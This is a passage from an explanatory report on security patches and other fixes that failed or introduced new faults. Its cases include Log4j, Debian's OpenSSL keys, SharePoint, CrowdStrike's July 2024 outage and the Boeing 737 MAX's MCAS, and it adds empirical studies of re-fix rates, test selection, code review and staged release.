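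Vumetric, which catalogues vulnerabilities, dates the crash flaw to 18 December. Version 2.17.0 stopped Log4j from expanding lookups inside other lookups, except in the configuration file. It also removed support for LDAP, a protocol JNDI had used to reach remote servers. The component that writes logs to a database could still load outside code through JNDI if an attacker could edit the configuration file.

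Ten days later, on 28 December, Apache disclosed the fourth flaw and restricted the affected component in version 2.17.1. Apache no longer accepts reports that assume an attacker can edit the configuration, so it would not count this flaw as a vulnerability today.

Users who installed every fix updated four times in 18 days, but only the second flaw was clearly a failure of the first fix. Apache's lists of affected versions show that the third and fourth flaws dated from test versions of Log4j 2, before any of these fixes. People found them in December 2021 because so many were looking for flaws. For the re-fix ratio, the sequence is therefore closer to one follow-up and two new discoveries than to three follow-ups.

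Removing message lookups worked better than filtering them because a filter has to anticipate every dangerous input and every route it might take. Apache first told users who couldn't upgrade to disable message lookups by changing a setting, but withdrew this advice after finding that some ways of writing to the log bypassed the setting. Version 2.16.0 removed the feature itself, so nobody had to identify every route to it. In Gu and colleagues' terms, the removal covered every input that exploited message lookups, but it also disrupted every program that used them legitimately. It didn't address lookups in the configuration file, where the next flaw turned up.

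Developers can't always remove the feature. Markovic (2026), in *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next*, describes a flaw in the webmail program Roundcube that could make a mail server contact computers on a private network. In March 2026 the developers blocked links to private addresses. Their check missed other ways of writing the same addresses, as well as domain names that resolved to them. The developers closed these gaps under three more CVEs, in May, July and August.

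### Debian's OpenSSL keys, 2006 to 2008

A fix unrelated to security can still open a security hole. Debian, a version of Linux, includes OpenSSL, a library that programs use to generate secret keys. In 2006 a user reported that Valgrind, a tool for finding memory errors, gave warnings about OpenSSL's random number generator because the generator mixed in memory that no program had set to a known value. That is usually a mistake, but here it was harmless.

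Debian's maintainer traced the warnings to two nearly identical lines of code. He could safely have removed one, but the other mixed in all the randomness that OpenSSL collected. He asked on the OpenSSL developers' mailing list about removing both, and said he did not know what effect this would have. One developer replied that he was in favour if it helped with debugging, and the maintainer removed both lines.

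Only the process ID still varied. Linux assigns this number to each running program, and by default it went up to 32,767. Each combination of key type, key length and processor type therefore had at most 32,767 possible keys, or about 15 bits of randomness. The security researcher HD Moore generated complete sets of keys for two common types in two hours on 31 processor cores. Ordinary tests would not have caught the fault, because the keys looked normal and worked. The faulty version entered Debian's development release in September 2006, and Debian announced the problem on 13 May 2008, after its developer Luciano Bello discovered it.

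Installing the corrected library did not repair existing keys. Administrators had to find and replace every key that an affected machine had generated in those 20 months, obtain new certificates for websites, and remove the old keys from every computer that trusted them. They also had to replace any DSA key they had used on an affected machine, even if they had generated it elsewhere, because signing with it there could reveal the key.

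The total cost is unknown, but replacing the weak keys was slow. In *When Private Keys Are Public*, Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009) scanned more than 50,000 secure web servers every day and found 751 with weak keys. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers vulnerable at the start of the survey were still vulnerable.

### SharePoint, July 2025

In May 2025 a researcher at a hacking competition demonstrated two flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents within an organisation. Together, the flaws let an outsider run code on a SharePoint server without logging in. Microsoft patched both on 8 July, but attackers found ways around the patches, and by 18 July the security company Eye Security was seeing break-ins. Microsoft released stronger fixes on 20 and 21 July. PatchDayAlert's *The patch that wasn't* attributes the failure to the scope of the first patch, not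 its speed.

Microsoft dated the earliest attempts to exploit the original flaws to 7 July, before the patch came out. Those attackers can't have learned about the flaws from the patch, although it may have helped others find the bypasses. As with Debian, installing the final fix wasn't enough. Attackers had stolen cryptographic keys from some servers and could use them to get back in after the update, so Microsoft told customers to replace the keys as well.

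In 2026, Microsoft fixed a flaw in its antivirus program, Defender, and then a related one. Petri's *Microsoft Defender Patches Keep Getting Bypassed By New Exploit Variants* describes a third attack that worked on fully updated versions of Windows.

### How often security fixes fail

Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, collected 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in open-source projects. They searched each project's history for later commits that named the vulnerability or its first fix, and found 682 vulnerabilities with more than one commit. They excluded 242 whose commits all came within 24 hours, assuming developers had split the fix into pieces. They then read the commits for a random sample of 50 of the remaining 440.

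The first fix was incomplete for 26 of the 50 sampled vulnerabilities and caused a regression for 17. Four had both problems, so 39 had a faulty fix. The 440 made up 14.2% of all the vulnerabilities, which suggests that about 7% of the total had incomplete fixes, 5% had regressive ones, and 11% had at least one of the two problems. Because the sample is small, the share with incomplete fixes could plausibly be anywhere from 5 to 9%.

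Incomplete fixes typically got a follow-up after about six months, compared with one month for regressions. This is probably because users run into regressions and complain, whereas an incomplete security fix looks fine until someone attacks it or studies it closely.

Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, examined 25,113 vulnerabilities with open-source patches listed in the US National Vulnerability Database. Of these, 1,646 had more than one patch, and the researchers classified them all by hand:

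| Reason for more than one patch | Vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Different branches or projects needed their own patches | 830 |
| Different places in one branch needed their own patches | 30 |
| A temporary workaround came before the full fix | 16 |
| Documentation, tests or similar changes came separately | 128 |
| The first fix was incomplete | 641 |
| The first fix introduced a bug | 119 |

(A vulnerability can belong to more than one category.)

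The largest group mostly reflects routine work, such as Apache's separate releases of the Log4j fixes for older versions of Java. The 641 incomplete fixes are 2.6% of the 25,113 vulnerabilities, well below Li and Paxson's 7%. One likely reason is that the database's staff rarely add follow-up patches released after they publish an entry.

But Li and Paxson's method also misses some incomplete fixes. Qi and colleagues give the time between patches for 518 of the incomplete fixes they studied, and in 336 cases it was less than a day. Li and Paxson would have excluded all 336 as harmless. Most of them probably did little damage, since few users would have installed the first patch before the second arrived.

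The first fix for CVE-2018-7191 introduced a bug. The Linux kernel did not properly check the name of a new network device, and a name with illegal characters could crash the system. The first patch called an existing function to check the name and treated any result other than zero as an error. The function returned a negative number for a bad name and zero or a positive number for a good one, so, according to Qi and colleagues, the patch rejected most valid names. The follow-up patch changed one condition, from `if (err)` to `if (err < 0)`.

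In almost all the cases where the first patch created a new vulnerability, a highly experienced developer committed it, typically a founder or core developer of the project. This seems to conflict with Yin and colleagues' view that incorrect fixes tend to come from people who don't know the code. Both may be true, though, because projects probably give security reports to their most trusted developers, who would then also make most of the mistakes.

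In *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes*, Liu and colleagues examined why 26 security fixes in the Linux kernel failed. They found the cases by searching vulnerability databases for the words "incomplete" and "incorrect", so the study can't be used to estimate how often such fixes fail. Some developers had treated the symptom of a crash without finding its cause, while others understood the cause but missed similar code elsewhere. One fix covered several file systems but left out tmpfs, which keeps files in memory.

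The remaining developers made mistakes in the new code. A 2005 fix cleared the same field twice but not the one next to it, which leaked data from kernel memory. Nobody corrected this for 1,564 days. Liu and colleagues also built a tool that looks for code similar to the code changed by an earlier fix. They ran it on 1,615 kernel CVEs and found two more incomplete fixes.

Security fixes also create some of the vulnerabilities that later fixes repair. According to Beale, Oren Yomtov of Terra Security found in 2026 that 3.2% of kernel CVEs came from commits that fixed other CVEs. If each CVE has one fix, that is about three new vulnerabilities for every 100 fixes, far too few for the cycle to sustain itself. The figure leaves out incomplete fixes, and it will probably rise as people find more vulnerabilities caused by recent fixes.

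Yomtov also searched published CVE records and GitHub's reviewed advisories for statements that an earlier fix was incomplete or that attackers could bypass it. Such statements were rare for years, according to Markovic, but in 2026 the share of open-source fixes on GitHub later reported as broken rose about eightfold. Kobie (2026), in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability ‘maps’*, dates the jump to the spring, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced models with strong hacking skills, but notes that Terra Security did not directly blame AI.

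Better searching probably explains much of the rise, as in the kernel, so the rise does not show that developers were writing worse fixes. Yomtov's method also depends on companies admitting that a fix failed. In February 2026 Microsoft patched a Windows flaw that a hacking group was already using. Akamai found a way around the patch, and Microsoft fixed that in April under a new CVE number, in an advisory that did not mention the first. A search for admissions in advisories would miss this case.

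### Secrecy, haste and an opponent who reads the patch

Developers usually repair a vulnerability in private so that attackers don't learn about it first, which leaves fewer people to review or test the fix. Some developers also disguise the fix. According to PentesterLab (2026), critics complained for years that kernel developers fixed security faults without labelling them, and maintainers have long mixed security fixes with unrelated renaming and reformatting to slow attackers down. These unrelated changes also make the patch harder for reviewers to understand.

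Open-source projects often expose a vulnerability by publishing its fix before users know they need it. Li and Paxson found that, for more than half of the vulnerabilities they studied, developers had committed the fix over a week before anyone announced the vulnerability. An attacker watching the project's public history could study the fix during that time.

Developers can also have the opposite problem of needing to rush a fix. About a fifth of the vulnerabilities became public before there was a fix, so attackers already knew about them while developers were working. Some developers release a workaround first. In 2023, the developers of Chamilo, a program for online courses, limited what browsers would do with dangerous uploaded files, and began filtering the files 16 days later.

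Companies may also spend too little on fixes. Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which buys reports of vulnerabilities from researchers, told Hurley (2022) that software companies preferred to have their engineers work on the next version. He said that 10 to 20% of the bugs his organisation was buying resulted from faulty or incomplete patches. That does not mean that 10 to 20% of patches were faulty, because researchers looking for bugs to sell have good reason to start with recent patches.

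Attackers also have reason to study patches, because a patch shows them where the fault was and what the developer thought was wrong with it. Maddie Stone of Google studied *zero-days*, flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. MIT Technology Review's *Google says it’s too easy for hackers to find new security flaws* (2021) describes a Microsoft flaw that needed several updates. After some of them, attackers had to change only a line or two of their code to make it work again. TechRadar's *Lazy software fixes are creating even more problems for security teams* (2022) reports that Google later concluded that more thorough patches and regression tests could have prevented at least half of the 18 zero-days found in the first half of 2022.

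Yomtov found that fixes for vulnerabilities the US government lists as exploited were about four times as likely to be reported broken as other fixes from the same companies. He thinks this is because more people study them. Developers may also rush these fixes, since they are under the most pressure when attacks have already begun. If attention fully explains the difference, other fixes are broken just as often, but fewer of their faults have been noticed.

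Yomtov advises developers to search their own patch for gaps before they release it. Older automated tools are little help with this. Qi and colleagues tested small machine-learning models trained to recognise vulnerable code. One, CodeBERT, detected 39% of ordinary vulnerabilities but only 10% of those left by incomplete fixes. The models often classified a piece of code the same way before the first fix, after it and after the final fix. The researchers left out large language models because their training data might have included the answers.

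### Why most users should still install patches quickly

Most security patches have no recorded fault. Li and Paxson's estimates imply that about 89% were neither incomplete nor regressive, and Beale's figures imply that at least 91% of kernel CVE fixes had no tagged follow-up within two years. The true shares of patches without faults are lower, because both methods miss some faulty fixes. But even a faulty patch is often better than none. Log4j 2.15.0 blocked the original attack on programs that used the default settings, and a SharePoint server without the 8 July patch was open to both the attack that the patch blocked and the bypass.

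Waiting for others to find the problems has a cost too, and Li and Paxson's figures allow a rough comparison. About 5% of security patches cause a regression, and developers take more than 33 days to repair half of those. A company that waits 33 days before installing each patch will therefore avoid a regression about 2.5% of the time. In exchange, it leaves every hole open for 33 days. If q is the chance of a break-in through one of these holes during that time, waiting pays only if

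0.025 × (cost of a regression) > q × (cost of a break-in).

If q is 1%, waiting is worthwhile only if the average regression costs at least 40% as much as a break-in. Few regressions are that expensive, although an update to CrowdStrike's security software caused a very costly outage in July 2024. For a flaw that attackers are already using, q can be far higher than 1%. It may also be rising in general. Security researchers quoted in Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) worry that AI will let attackers exploit new flaws much faster than organisations can patch them. For a machine that outsiders can hardly reach, q might be only 0.1%. Waiting would then be worthwhile if the average regression cost more than 4% as much as a break-in, which is plausible for a system that has to run without interruption.

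## CrowdStrike's July 2024 update and the checks meant to catch bad changes

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out an update that crashed Windows computers around the world. The update was meant to collect data on new methods of attack, which made it urgent for much the same reason as a security patch, although it did not repair a known fault. Microsoft estimated in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that it affected 8.5 million machines, less than 1% of all Windows machines.

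### The twenty-first input

CrowdStrike's program, Falcon, runs partly inside the Windows kernel, where an error can crash the whole computer. It receives two kinds of update. New versions of the program go first to CrowdStrike's own staff, then to early adopters and then to everyone else, and customers can choose to stay one or two versions behind. The other kind, small files of detection rules, was not released in stages. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) classes these files as configuration data, not code.

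Falcon 7.11 added a type of rule for attacks that misuse named pipes, a channel through which Windows programs exchange data. A definitions file stated that these rules could examine 21 inputs, but the program supplied only 20. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how this led to the crash:

1. CrowdStrike released version 7.11 on 28 February, with the mismatch in it.
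2. Between 5 March and 24 April it released four rules of the new type. All of them had a wildcard in the 21st field, which means that any value will do, so Falcon never looked for the missing input.
3. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July it released two more rules. One of them required a particular value in the 21st field.
4. The next time Windows reported activity of this kind, Falcon tried to read the 21st item in a list of 20. It read memory beyond the end of the list, and Windows crashed.

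CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. This protected machines that came online later but did not fix those that had already crashed. Microsoft published instructions for repairing the crashed machines by hand. By 29 July, about 99% of Falcon's Windows installations were back online.

### Why the checks missed it

| Check | What it tested | Why it missed the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Data and alerts in 12 cases, on all supported versions of Windows | Every case had a wildcard in field 21 |
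| Microsoft's certification | Each new version of Falcon, with the rule files of the time | The July file did not exist yet |
| Staged release of version 7.11 | The new program on real machines | No rule used field 21 yet |
| Stress test on 5 March | Speed, use of resources and number of detections | The test rule accepted any value |
| First four rules in use | Behaviour on customers' machines | All had a wildcard in field 21 |
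| Content Validator | Each rule file against the definitions file | The definitions file wrongly promised 21 inputs |

The first five of the six checks never made Falcon read the 21st input, so repeating them would have achieved nothing. The validator did process the new rule, but it assumed the wrong number of inputs. If each check missed a fifth of all faulty changes, and their misses were independent, only about one faulty change in 16,000 would get past all six. The misses were not independent here, because the first five checks all left the same input untested.

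CrowdStrike lacked two simple checks that would have prevented the crash. Its build process did not check that Falcon supplied all 21 expected inputs, when it supplied only 20, and Falcon did not check the length of the list before reading from it. CrowdStrike added both checks within about a week. It also wrote tests that put a specific value in each field, and corrected Falcon to supply all 21 inputs. Older copies of Falcon would still supply 20, so the validator now accepts only a wildcard in the 21st field.

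CrowdStrike now also tests every new rule, not just the first of each type. It sends rule files to a small group of machines first and then to larger groups, waiting at each stage, and gives customers more control over when they receive them. These changes guard against the July fault in several ways. How well they would stop a different fault depends on how well each kind of check works in general.

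### Choosing which regression tests to run

Brooks's ideal of rerunning every test after every fix is impractical for large projects. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) covers 90 days of work on BMW's self-driving software, which had 6,091 tests and about 34,000 commits in that period. Running every test on every commit would have meant about 2.3 million test runs a day.

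One solution is to run only the tests that use the changed code, but that can still be a large share of them. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (Plyusnin, Antonov and colleagues, 2025) describes a company where such a system typically selected 40 to 50% of the tests on one major project. The company then trained a model to predict which tests a commit would cause to fail, based on which files the commit changed, how close they are to the test in the project's folders, and how often the test has failed in recent weeks. Running the 15% of tests that the model selects detects over 95% of the failures in about a sixth of the time.

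Facebook's *Predictive test selection* gives an even better result. The company ran a third of the tests that depended on the changed code and caught more than 99.9% of regressions before other engineers saw them. Both companies' figures are relative to their existing tests, so a regression that no test covers does not count as a miss.

Models that learn from past failures are weakened by *flaky* tests, which can pass or fail on the same code and produce many of the recorded failures. In JabRef, a program for managing references, flaky tests caused over 90% of 1,065 test failures. The models also have no earlier failures to learn from when a test has never failed before, which was true of 39% of the failing tests in the three projects that Jungwirth's team examined.

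Jungwirth and colleagues therefore trained a model to rank tests, using data on which tests and code developers had changed in the same commit. They scored it by how early it placed the failing tests, on a scale where random order gets about 0.5 and the maximum is close to 1. It scored between 0.86 and 0.91, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for a model trained on past failures. It did worse than random order on two BMW commits where the failing test covered a large part of the system and had hardly ever changed, so the model had little to learn from. This is a serious weakness for catching regressions, because broad tests are the most likely to detect damage far from the change.

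### Code review and later defects

In code review, other developers read a change before it becomes part of the program. *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review* (2021) cites studies in which defects after release were less likely when more people took part in reviews and the reviewers were experienced and knew the project.

The evidence for this link is shaky. In *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* (2020), Krutauz, Dey and colleagues repeated a well-known study on its original data from Qt, a toolkit for building applications, and then on data from Google's Chrome browser. The apparent effect of review varied between releases and depended on which other variables they included. Models with no measure of review fitted the data as well or better. The best predictors were earlier defects, the amount of code and who had written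 it. Their analysis suggests that review can seem to matter more than it does because changes that nobody discussed tended to be in files that already had many defects, and those files went on to have more.

This does not show that review is useless. Chrome requires a review of every change, so the study could compare thorough reviews with hasty ones but had no unreviewed code for comparison. It also leaves out the defects that reviewers caught, because those never reached users.

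Reviewers are also running short of time. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, report that each developer submitted 51% more changes a month than a year earlier, mostly because of AI agents, while the share of changes reviewed within a day fell. (Testing may be under similar strain in the Linux kernel, where fewer fixes to older code carried a record of testing in 2026.)

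Meta now uses an automated system, RADAR, to review simpler changes and approve some of them without a human reviewer. Developers reverted the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and these changes caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. But RADAR handles changes that pass a series of safety rules, so they would probably have caused less trouble whoever reviewed them. A fairer test would compare them with equally low-risk changes that people had reviewed.

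### Predicting which changes are risky

RADAR relies partly on a risk score that Meta developed for code freezes, periods such as Black Friday when the company holds back changes to avoid outages. In *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk*, Abreu, Murali and colleagues (2024) tested several versions of the score on past changes. The version then in use combined about a dozen measures, including the number of files changed, the author's experience and whether the files had been involved in earlier incidents. The best alternative was a language model trained on code changes and their outcomes.

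| Changes blocked | Severe incidents caught by the model in use | Caught by the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Riskiest 5% | 18.7% | 26% |
| Riskiest 10% | 27.9% | 42% |
| Riskiest 50% | 84.6% | 89% |

With the model in use, a change scored in the riskiest 5% was about 12 times as likely to cause a severe incident as one in the safer half. But most changes that score as risky are harmless. If 10 changes in 100,000 would cause a severe incident, blocking the riskiest 5% delays 5,000 changes and prevents about two incidents, while the other eight come from changes outside that 5%.

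Such a score is therefore better for deciding which changes people should review more closely than for deciding which to block. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026), a study at Amazon's Prime Video, proposes a process in which the model flags a change and an engineer makes the decision. The model uses only the contents of the change, so it also works on new projects with no history of failures. A risk score probably would not have flagged CrowdStrike's rule file, which was a routine update and not code.

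### Staged release and automatic rollback

A staged release limits the damage from faults that the other checks miss. The company first sends the update to a small group of machines, often called a *canary*, and monitors them for crashes and other problems. Automatic rollback stops the release and restores the previous version if the failure rate passes a set limit.

Suppose CrowdStrike had first sent its July file to a random 1% of machines:

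1. If the company had again taken 78 minutes to withdraw the file, about 85,000 machines would have crashed instead of 8.5 million.
2. An automatic system could have reacted much faster, because each machine crashed soon after receiving the file. If machines received it at a steady rate and the system stopped the release after ten minutes, about 10,900 would have crashed.
3. The other 99% of machines would have been safe, but someone would still have had to repair those 10,900. Software can't restore the previous version on a machine that no longer starts.

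Small first stages are much worse at detecting rare failures. If one in 1,000 machines crashes on an ordinary day for unrelated reasons, a group of 85,000 machines will have about 85 crashes, and the number will often be nine or so higher or lower by chance. An update that crashes one extra machine in 10,000 would add eight or nine crashes to that group, too few to stand out, but 850 extra crashes across all 8.5 million machines.

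Large companies that use all of these checks still have outages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026) describes one that puts tens of thousands of changes a day through automated tests, review and canary release, and a small fraction of those changes still cause severe incidents.

### Side effects in Firefox

Many bad changes to Firefox get past tests and review. Su, Pradel and Chen (2026), in *RippleGUItester*, examined 97,347 changes that developers merged into the browser between May 2019 and January 2025. Mozilla's records link 11,910 of them, or 12.2%, to bugs they introduced. This is a minimum because it includes only recorded cases. The changes include new features as well as fixes, so the 12.2% is not a re-fix ratio.

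One of these changes corrected the web address that Firefox displayed when someone opened the list of saved passwords from the main menu. After the fix, if someone opened the list from a pop-up login window, it appeared inside the pop-up instead of the main window. Another fix restored a missing scrollbar to the settings page but made the search box shift whenever a search found nothing. A regression test would have caught the first side effect only if someone had thought to open the list from a pop-up and check that it appeared in the main window.

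*What Makes Software Bugs Escape Testing?* (Cotroneo, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026) compared 7,128 faults that were probably found after release with the same number found earlier. The escaped faults were concentrated in older code that developers had changed often. In C and C++, they also took longer to fix and needed more complex changes, but in Java the difference was small. This supports the suspicion that the post-release faults in Yin and colleagues' sample were harder to fix than average.

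RippleGUItester uses language models to look for side effects without a list of correct behaviours:

1. It reads the change and works out which of the user's activities it might affect. It also looks up earlier changes to the same lines, to find other features that depend on them.
2. It writes up to seven test scenarios, drawing on old bug reports for unusual ways to reach the same part of the program.
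3. It carries out the same clicks and keystrokes on the program as it was before the change and as it is after it.
4. It compares the screenshots and judges whether each difference was part of the change's purpose.

For the scrollbar fix, the tool first finds that the same code also supports the search box, so it tests searching too.

Su and colleagues ran the tool on 111 changes to Firefox and three other programs. It found 26 previously unknown bugs that were still in the latest versions. Developers have fixed 16 and confirmed two. They are still discussing six and said the other two were intended behaviour. The tool also found 13 (28%) of the 46 known bugs in a set of 30 Firefox changes. It missed most of the others because its scenarios lacked the steps needed to trigger them, such as dragging a panel that users normally only read.

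The tool took an average of 55 minutes and $5.99 per change, which is cheap for a large project. But 171 of its 319 reports were false alarms, including 41 from the 30 Firefox changes. Firefox merged about 47 changes a day over the period studied, so at the same false-alarm rate its developers would have to dismiss more than 60 false alarms daily.

### Tests written for a single change

Most automatically generated tests pass when they are created and are meant to catch later regressions. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe tests that are meant to pass on the old version of a program and fail on the new one, which shows that the change altered some behaviour.

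To create these tests, a language model reads the change and its description and lists mistakes a programmer might make in carrying it out. It plants each mistake in a copy of the old program and writes a test that distinguishes the copy from the original. The system then runs the test on the real change. This method produced a failing test for 7.9% of changes, compared with 1.6 to 3.6% when the system wrote its tests without seeing the change.

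A developer can't tell from a failing test alone whether the new behaviour is wrong, because the correct behaviour is often specified vaguely or not at all, and the change may be intentional. Meta uses automated judges to discard likely false alarms, which has cut human reviewers' work by about 70%. Developers checking a new language model before release have a similar problem, since they can't list every behaviour that should stay the same.

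The researchers then asked 41 engineers whether the behaviour they had found was intended. Eight confirmed a bug, and four of those bugs would have caused serious failures. Engineers needed only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm, so catching four serious bugs seems well worth sending 41 messages. But the system had concentrated on changes that a risk model rated as dangerous, and it would probably find fewer serious bugs per message among ordinary changes.

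### The cost of waiting

If a check catches a share c of faulty fixes before release, it lowers the re-fix ratio from R to (1 − c)R. A tool that caught 28% would reduce a ratio of 0.2 to 0.14, and the average number of fixes per fault from 1.25 to 1.17. But every check also delays good fixes, which leaves the original faults live for longer.

The same trade-off applies to protective updates like CrowdStrike's. Suppose an update has a probability p of crashing N machines, and that a first stage of D hours would reveal the problem in time to save nearly all of them. During those hours, attackers break into h machines an hour that the update would have protected. If a break-in costs k times as much as a crash, the first stage is worthwhile if

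pN > khD.

With p at one in 10,000 and N at 8.5 million, the first stage prevents an average of 850 crashes per update. If a break-in does ten times as much harm as a crash, a four-hour stage is worthwhile as long as attackers are breaking into fewer than about 21 machines an hour. With a ten-minute stage, the limit rises to 510. Ten minutes is too short to reveal a rare or slow failure, but it would probably have been enough to stop CrowdStrike's July file.

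## The Boeing 737 MAX and other safety measures that caused disasters

Boeing added a control function called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to its 737 MAX airliner to fix a side effect of new engines, but the function was faulty. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Boeing took two years from the first crash to correct MCAS, whereas CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes.

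### From larger engines to MCAS

In 2011, facing a more fuel-efficient rival from Airbus, Boeing chose to put new engines on its existing 737 instead of designing a new aircraft. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), by the Democratic staff of the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, reports that the previous model's engines cleared the ground by only 17 inches, so Boeing mounted the larger new engines further forward and higher up.

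This changed how the aircraft handled at a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Near a stall and in very tight turns, the pilot's control column became easier to pull than the rules allow, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the aircraft (FAA, 2020). Airliners rarely fly in these conditions, but Boeing still had to meet the rules. It tried small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then turned to software. MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down and make the column harder to pull.

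The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and only when both the angle of attack and the g-force were high. In March 2016, a year before the FAA certified the 737 MAX, test pilots found that it also handled badly near stalls at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to correct this. Because control surfaces have less effect at low speed, the new version could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees, about four times as far. On the delivered aircraft, a high angle of attack was enough to trigger MCAS, without a high g-force, if the flaps were up and the autopilot was off.

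Every 737 MAX has two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. In December 2015, a Boeing engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS. In June 2016, after MCAS had worked against a test pilot's corrections, another engineer wrote that a pilot struggling against it might gradually end up with the stabiliser far out of position. That engineer did not think this was a safety issue.

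Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its military refuelling tanker. According to the House committee, that version used at least two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation and had less power. The tanker's pilots could also stop it by pulling back on the column.

### How one false reading caused each crash

*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the sequence of events on both flights. On the Lion Air aircraft, a repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement left sensor, which read about 20 degrees higher than the right one.

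1. As the aircraft took off, the false reading set off the captain's stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The captain's speed and altitude displays also disagreed with the first officer's.
2. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS became active and pushed the nose down for ten seconds.
3. The crew pushed the nose back up with the electric trim switches, which also move the stabiliser. Releasing the switches reset MCAS. The reading was still high, so MCAS acted again after five seconds.
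4. The crew extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off, and then retracted them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes.
5. The crew did not fully counter the last few inputs. Each one moved the stabiliser by a fixed amount from wherever it already was, so the movements added up until pulling on the column could no longer hold the nose up.

A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. The captain turned off the electric trim with two cutout switches, which also disabled MCAS, and the crew landed safely using the manual trim. But they did not record the stick shaker warning or their use of the runaway stabiliser checklist in the aircraft's log. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* notes that Indonesia's investigators listed this omission among nine factors that contributed to the crash.

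The FAA first responded on 7 November 2018 with an emergency order for pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. It intended the order to be temporary while Boeing worked on the software. A month later, the FAA estimated that an uncorrected MCAS would cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime, but the aircraft kept flying.

On the Ethiopian flight, the left sensor's reading jumped to 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, 59.2 degrees above the right one. The NTSB found that an object, most likely a bird, had knocked off the sensor's vane. Ethiopia's investigators left the evidence for this out of their final report. MCAS pushed the nose down twice. The captain only partly countered the first input, so the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew apparently used the cutout switches. That stopped MCAS, but it also disabled the electric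 trim they needed to correct the stabiliser, and they had to keep pulling on the column. About 32 seconds before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests they had turned it back on. They made two brief corrections, and five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again.

The emergency order was therefore an incomplete fix. Following it could stop further MCAS inputs, but a crew that acted late still had to recover from the earlier ones.

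### Why the hazard analysis missed it

Boeing considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It rated this hazard in normal flight as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and a major hazard did not require a second sensor. To check the rating, Boeing moved the stabiliser in a flight simulator as MCAS would and observed the pilots. But it did not simulate a faulty sensor, so the test pilots did not also have to deal with the stick shaker and the conflicting speed and altitude warnings, as the pilots on the two flights did.

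Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise a runaway stabiliser and respond within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator test, one of its own test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond and found the result catastrophic. Boeing repeated this finding in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, but the House committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA. Boeing's engineers and test pilots judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one. Indonesia's investigators, quoted by AirlineRatings, concluded that the assumptions about crews were incorrect and inconsistent with the "major" rating.

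Boeing reassessed the hazard after making MCAS stronger in 2016 and kept the same rating. It had tested the new version under the old assumptions. Similarly, CrowdStrike's successive checks all left the same input untested.

Outsiders had little chance to correct the mistake. In 2013 Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS externally as an addition to an existing system, because emphasising that it was new might bring "greater certification and training impact". Within hours of approving the stronger version, Boeing asked the FAA for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the official who agreed did not know that MCAS had been strengthened. Boeing told the committee that it had repeatedly disclosed MCAS to the FAA and had called it new. These accounts could both be true, because an international review found that the FAA received information about MCAS in fragments that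 went to disconnected groups.

Adams's data from IBM led to the rule that a fix is worthwhile only if it removes more failures than it adds. MCAS dealt with conditions airliners rarely encounter but depended on a sensor known to fail. CNN found at least 216 reports since 2004 of such sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment. Most of those faults would have been minor on an aircraft without MCAS.

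### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX on 13 March 2019 and approved its return on 18 November 2020, after more than 60,000 hours of work by its staff.

| Weakness in the original | Change |
|---|---|
| One sensor could trigger MCAS | MCAS compares both sensors and does not use a reading that differs from the other by more than 5.5 degrees |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly on the same false reading | It acts only once until the angle of attack has returned to a low value |
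| Successive movements added up | A limit leaves pilots enough control to hold the nose up with the column |
| A rare computer fault could also move the stabiliser | The two flight computers check each other's commands |
| The warning that the sensors disagreed worked only with an optional gauge | The warning works on every aircraft |
| Pilots had too little information | Eight new or revised procedures, and extra training |

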